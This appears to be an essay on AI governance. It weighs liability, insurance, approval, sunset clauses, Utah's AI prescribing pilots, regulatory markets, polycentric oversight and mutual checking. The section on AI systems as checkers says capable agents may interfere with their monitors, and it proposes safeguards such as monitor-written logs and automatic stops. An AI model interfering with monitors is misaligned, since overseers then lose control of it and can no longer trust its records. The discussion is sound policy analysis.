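An advantage of liability is that officials do not need to understand the product. The company usually knows the most about the risks, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Liability works reasonably well when the harm is moderate and the victims can tell who caused it.

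Legal liability works badly for catastrophes, even if courts never make mistakes. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could spend $2 billion on a safety measure that removes a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm. The measure is well worth the money because it prevents $10 billion of expected harm. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so the measure reduces its own expected losses by only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. A purely self-interested board would turn it down. If the catastrophe left nobody to sue, the company would not face even that expected loss.

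Compulsory insurance gives a second company a reason to look for faults before an accident. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if one burst. Boilers burst often enough for an insurer to learn which were dangerous, but no insurer has a similar record of AI catastrophes. Every policy also limits what the insurer has to pay, so the insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm above that limit.

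Approval suits irreversible errors better, because nothing happens until somebody has checked. It still needs officials who can judge what they are approving, as the FDA's reviewers mostly can for now. According to Rost, 76% of the AI devices they have authorised are for radiology. AI products also change after their release. The FDA now lets manufacturers get a plan for later changes approved in advance. This saves time, but a mistake in the plan could affect every change made under it.

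Officials who approve a deadly drug face public anger, while those who delay a good one rarely do, because patients don't know that the drug would have saved them. Approval therefore tends to be slow. A more serious problem for AI is that approval usually applies to products on sale. An approval rule would have to cover large training runs and internal use to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

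### Laws that expire

Legislators can get any of these rules wrong, and a sunset clause, or expiry date, makes them reconsider them. People who benefit from a bad law can usually keep it by preventing a vote, but with a sunset clause they need legislators to vote to renew it.

Evidence is mixed on whether such reviews change anything. Texas has reviewed its state agencies on a schedule since the late 1970s and has abolished dozens of them, though other agencies often took over the work. Several other states adopted laws requiring similar reviews in the 1970s and later dropped them, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies.

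The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is a harder test of expiry dates, since it involved secret powers. Congress set expiry dates for several of its surveillance provisions and renewed them in 2006, 2010 and 2011. From 2006 the government secretly used one provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the programme in 2013. When the provision expired in June 2015, Congress replaced it with a law that ended bulk collection. The scheduled reviews had achieved little while the main facts were secret, but the deadline mattered a good deal once they were public, because the programme's supporters needed Congress to vote to keep it.

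Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply the same idea to AI agents, which can keep running after the person who set them up has moved to another job. Each agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose and a date on which it stops unless the owner renews it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is rough. If renewal takes one click, owners will probably renew everything, as Congress did for years.

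### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah combines expiry dates with permission granted in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for 12 months, then extend this up to twice, by 12 months each time. An earlier version of the underlying law, in Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes*, also had an expiry date.

Since October 2026, Nolla Health's AI has been able to prescribe acne creams to adults in Utah without a visit to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, each day. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes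 a somewhat different general procedure, with two doctors approving each prescription at first, then weekly reviews, and finally a monthly check of at least 10%.

These stages are good at finding common faults but much worse at finding rare ones. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 100, the chance that it makes none with the first 100 patients is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the chance that it makes none with 500 is under 1%. If the mistake affects one patient in 1,000, the chance that it makes none with 500 is 61%. The limits on what the AI may do therefore protect patients more than counting its mistakes does. The AI may choose only from a list of approved creams, and it must turn away children, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

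To move to lighter supervision, a pilot must show that the AI agrees with doctors at least 95% of the time and has caught every case it was supposed to block or hand over. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. But a doctor can agree with a wrong recommendation, and one who has approved dozens of sensible prescriptions may stop reading new ones closely.

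Errors can also make supervision stricter again. A company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription. The office's published rules include no similar automatic step for a gradual rise in ordinary mistakes, although the office can change or end a pilot at any time.

Such a rise would be hard to see in a small sample. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a month, doctors check 20 of them, and the error rate goes up from 1% to 5%. The next sample would still have a 36% chance of containing no errors. A better rule would be to restore full approval if more than two of the last 100 checked prescriptions were wrong. This would detect the higher rate 88% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 8% of the time if the rate had stayed at 1%. But at 20 checks a month, it takes five months to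 collect 100, which is a strong argument for larger samples.

People disagreed about the risk of Utah's first prescribing pilot, in which a company called Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending suspending the pilot immediately and objecting that nobody had consulted the board. The state refused the next day. It explained in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board had only an advisory role.

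The refusal was defensible while doctors checked everything, but it left the people with the most medical knowledge unable to stop the pilot. They did gain some influence, because the board set up a working group that now discusses new proposals with the office. The state has also made Doctronic's conditions stricter, though not necessarily because of the letter. At first the AI could move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total, but now it needs 250 in each group of medicines. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

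Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI has progressed slowly. Local journalists obtained data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). State figures reported by TechTarget show that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later. The office will need those results when it decides whether to extend the pilot.

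The best feature of staged permission is that delay hurts the company. Under most regulation, a company that withholds data can keep selling. In Utah, it needs the office's approval to move to the next stage, and its permission expires unless renewed. The weakness is that the companies compile the monthly reports themselves, so much depends on how well the office carries out its legal duty to audit them.

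The state has also kept liability in place. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, forbids the company to disclaim responsibility for medical harm in its terms of service. Companies must carry insurance for errors by the AI or show that they can pay for them, and every prescription bears a licensed doctor's name. These rules suit acne cream because the harm is limited and a patient knows whom to sue.

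### Licensed private verifiers

Few governments have enough experts to run such trials for every use of AI. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed "regulatory markets" to make up for the shortage. A government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private firms to make sure companies met it. Every company would have to hire one of these firms, whereas hiring one is optional under California's SB 813. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would supervise them and could withdraw their licences. A UN scientific panel lists the idea among its options, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

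One objection is that verifiers will also compete to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed.

Whether a verifier profits from leniency depends on how likely the government is to find out. Suppose a strict verifier earns $20 million a year, could earn $30 million by being lenient, and would lose $100 million if it lost its licence. Leniency pays if the chance of losing the licence is below 10% a year. The government can raise that chance by retesting some of the products each verifier has passed, much as Duflo's second teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements in Gujarat.

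Regulatory markets are a promising way to control frequent, measurable harms such as self-driving car crashes, because a lenient verifier's clients would soon have more crashes than other companies. They would not work for rare catastrophes, and relying on them to prevent irreversible errors is dangerous. A verifier that overlooks a 0.1% yearly risk of disaster has a 97% chance of a perfect record after 30 years, and it will look better than a strict competitor because it charges less and approves faster.

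### Several centres of power

Ostrom used the term polycentric governance for a system with many partly independent authorities, none in overall charge. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police forces. Small and medium-sized forces did better at direct services such as patrols, while large ones did better at running crime laboratories. Overseeing AI may be similar. A hospital is well placed to notice that a system fails its own patients, but only a few organisations have the staff and computing power to test a frontier model.

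Under such a system, each authority binds only those who depend on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that investors, hospitals and government purchasers could refuse to deal with an AI company that cannot name who checked its model and who could have stopped it. None of them needs a new law or treaty to do this. But a company can evade any one of them by finding a less demanding investor or customer.

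Having many authorities makes errors easier to notice, because one may see what the others miss. Their ability to stop a dangerous project depends on whether one refusal is enough. Suppose ten countries each have a 90% chance of refusing to let a company build a dangerous model. If the company needs only one country's permission, all ten must refuse to stop it, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If any one country can stop the model, it will almost certainly be stopped. But if each country also wrongly refuses 5% of safe models, about 40% of safe models will be blocked. These figures assume that the countries decide independently, but governments that share advisers may not.

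Overlapping powers also confuse the people being regulated. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. The office says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's powers. When two regulators share responsibility, each may assume the other has done the checking.

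### The libertarian objection

In the Econlib article, the economist Pierre Lemieux shares Harari's fear that AI could manipulate people on a large scale. But he calls it a "tragic illusion" to expect the state to protect people from it, because a government that controlled AI could turn it against anyone who disobeys. He thinks the risk is much lower if individuals, companies and decentralised governments all share the technology.

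Recent events give this objection some support. Many countries are becoming more autocratic, and American officials used an unexplained procedure to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Governments also tend to exempt their own armies and intelligence services from the rules they write.

Other parts of Lemieux's case look weaker now. In 2023 he doubted that artificial minds would advance quickly. Leaving AI alone has not spread control of it widely, since a few companies own the strongest models. Sharing a technology widely also gives poor protection if the technology resembles the home-made bombs in Bostrom's example.

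His argument is a good reason to limit a regulator's powers, but not to do without a regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues include among their precedents the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could forbid an action but could not govern. A regulator that could only halt a training run for a month, subject to appeal, would have little power to use against a dissident. It could still favour a friendly company by halting only that company's competitors, so it would have to publish its reasons for each halt.

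### AI systems as checkers

Any human supervisor may be too slow for agents that exchange thousands of messages a day, so institutions may want to give AI part of the work. A cautious approach is to let an AI checker stop an action or call a person, but never approve anything by itself. If such a checker is too strict, it mostly wastes time. Doctronic's system has a limited power to call a person, since it can pass difficult requests to a doctor.

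The checker can still miss what it should stop, especially if it shares a design with the system it is watching, and capable agents may interfere with it. Two precautions would help. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the monitoring system, never the agent, to write the record of what the agent did. And if the monitor stops working, the agents should stop too, just as a train brakes when its driver lets go of the handle. But stopping can also cause harm. An AI that could shut down a hospital's systems might injure patients if it did, so people have to decide beforehand which actions are safe to interrupt.

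### Who checks the checkers

Every design so far needs an institution to run it, and that institution may hide its own mistakes. Adding another to supervise it doesn't solve this, because the supervisor may hide its mistakes too. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, writing that "there is no last checker, only the next one". There are three ways to reduce the problem.

One way is to have rivals check each other, which requires no authority above them. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. Before the United States had a central bank, an association of New York banks examined any member that was the subject of rumours, because one failure could start a run on all of them. It could suspend or expel a member that did badly. In both cases, the inspectors would have suffered from any problems they missed.

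AI companies have started to check each other's work a little. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. But they share an interest in not alarming regulators, and neither pays for the other's accidents. In the American nuclear industry, if damage from one reactor exceeds its own insurance, the operators of all the others must contribute. A similar rule for AI would give each company a financial reason to worry about its least careful competitor, though it would work only if the companies could inspect each other without stealing secrets.

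Another answer is to write rules that take effect by default. In 2011 the US Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts in case it failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. It failed, and the cuts began in March 2013 although hardly anyone wanted them. Over the next six years Congress voted four times to loosen the limits. A default can overcome inaction, but not a determined majority. The EU has already postponed its own deadlines for high-risk AI. This matters less for a short halt, which may achieve its purpose before anyone can organise a vote to lift it. A default also forces whoever overrides it to do so openly.

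The remaining way is to avoid steps that nobody can undo. This requires the least of institutions, because a slow regulator does less lasting damage if people can still reverse its mistakes. Utah's office follows a version of this approach and says it is less willing to test a use of AI when the harm would be great and hard to undo. The same reasoning is a strong argument against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, since its developer can never recall the copies.

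This rule also has drawbacks. Delay can itself do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment, and a company that holds back cannot make its competitors do the same. Somebody must also decide in advance which steps are irreversible, and trial and error cannot correct a mistake in that decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require two people to agree before anyone takes such a step, which helps most if the two don't rely on the same advice.
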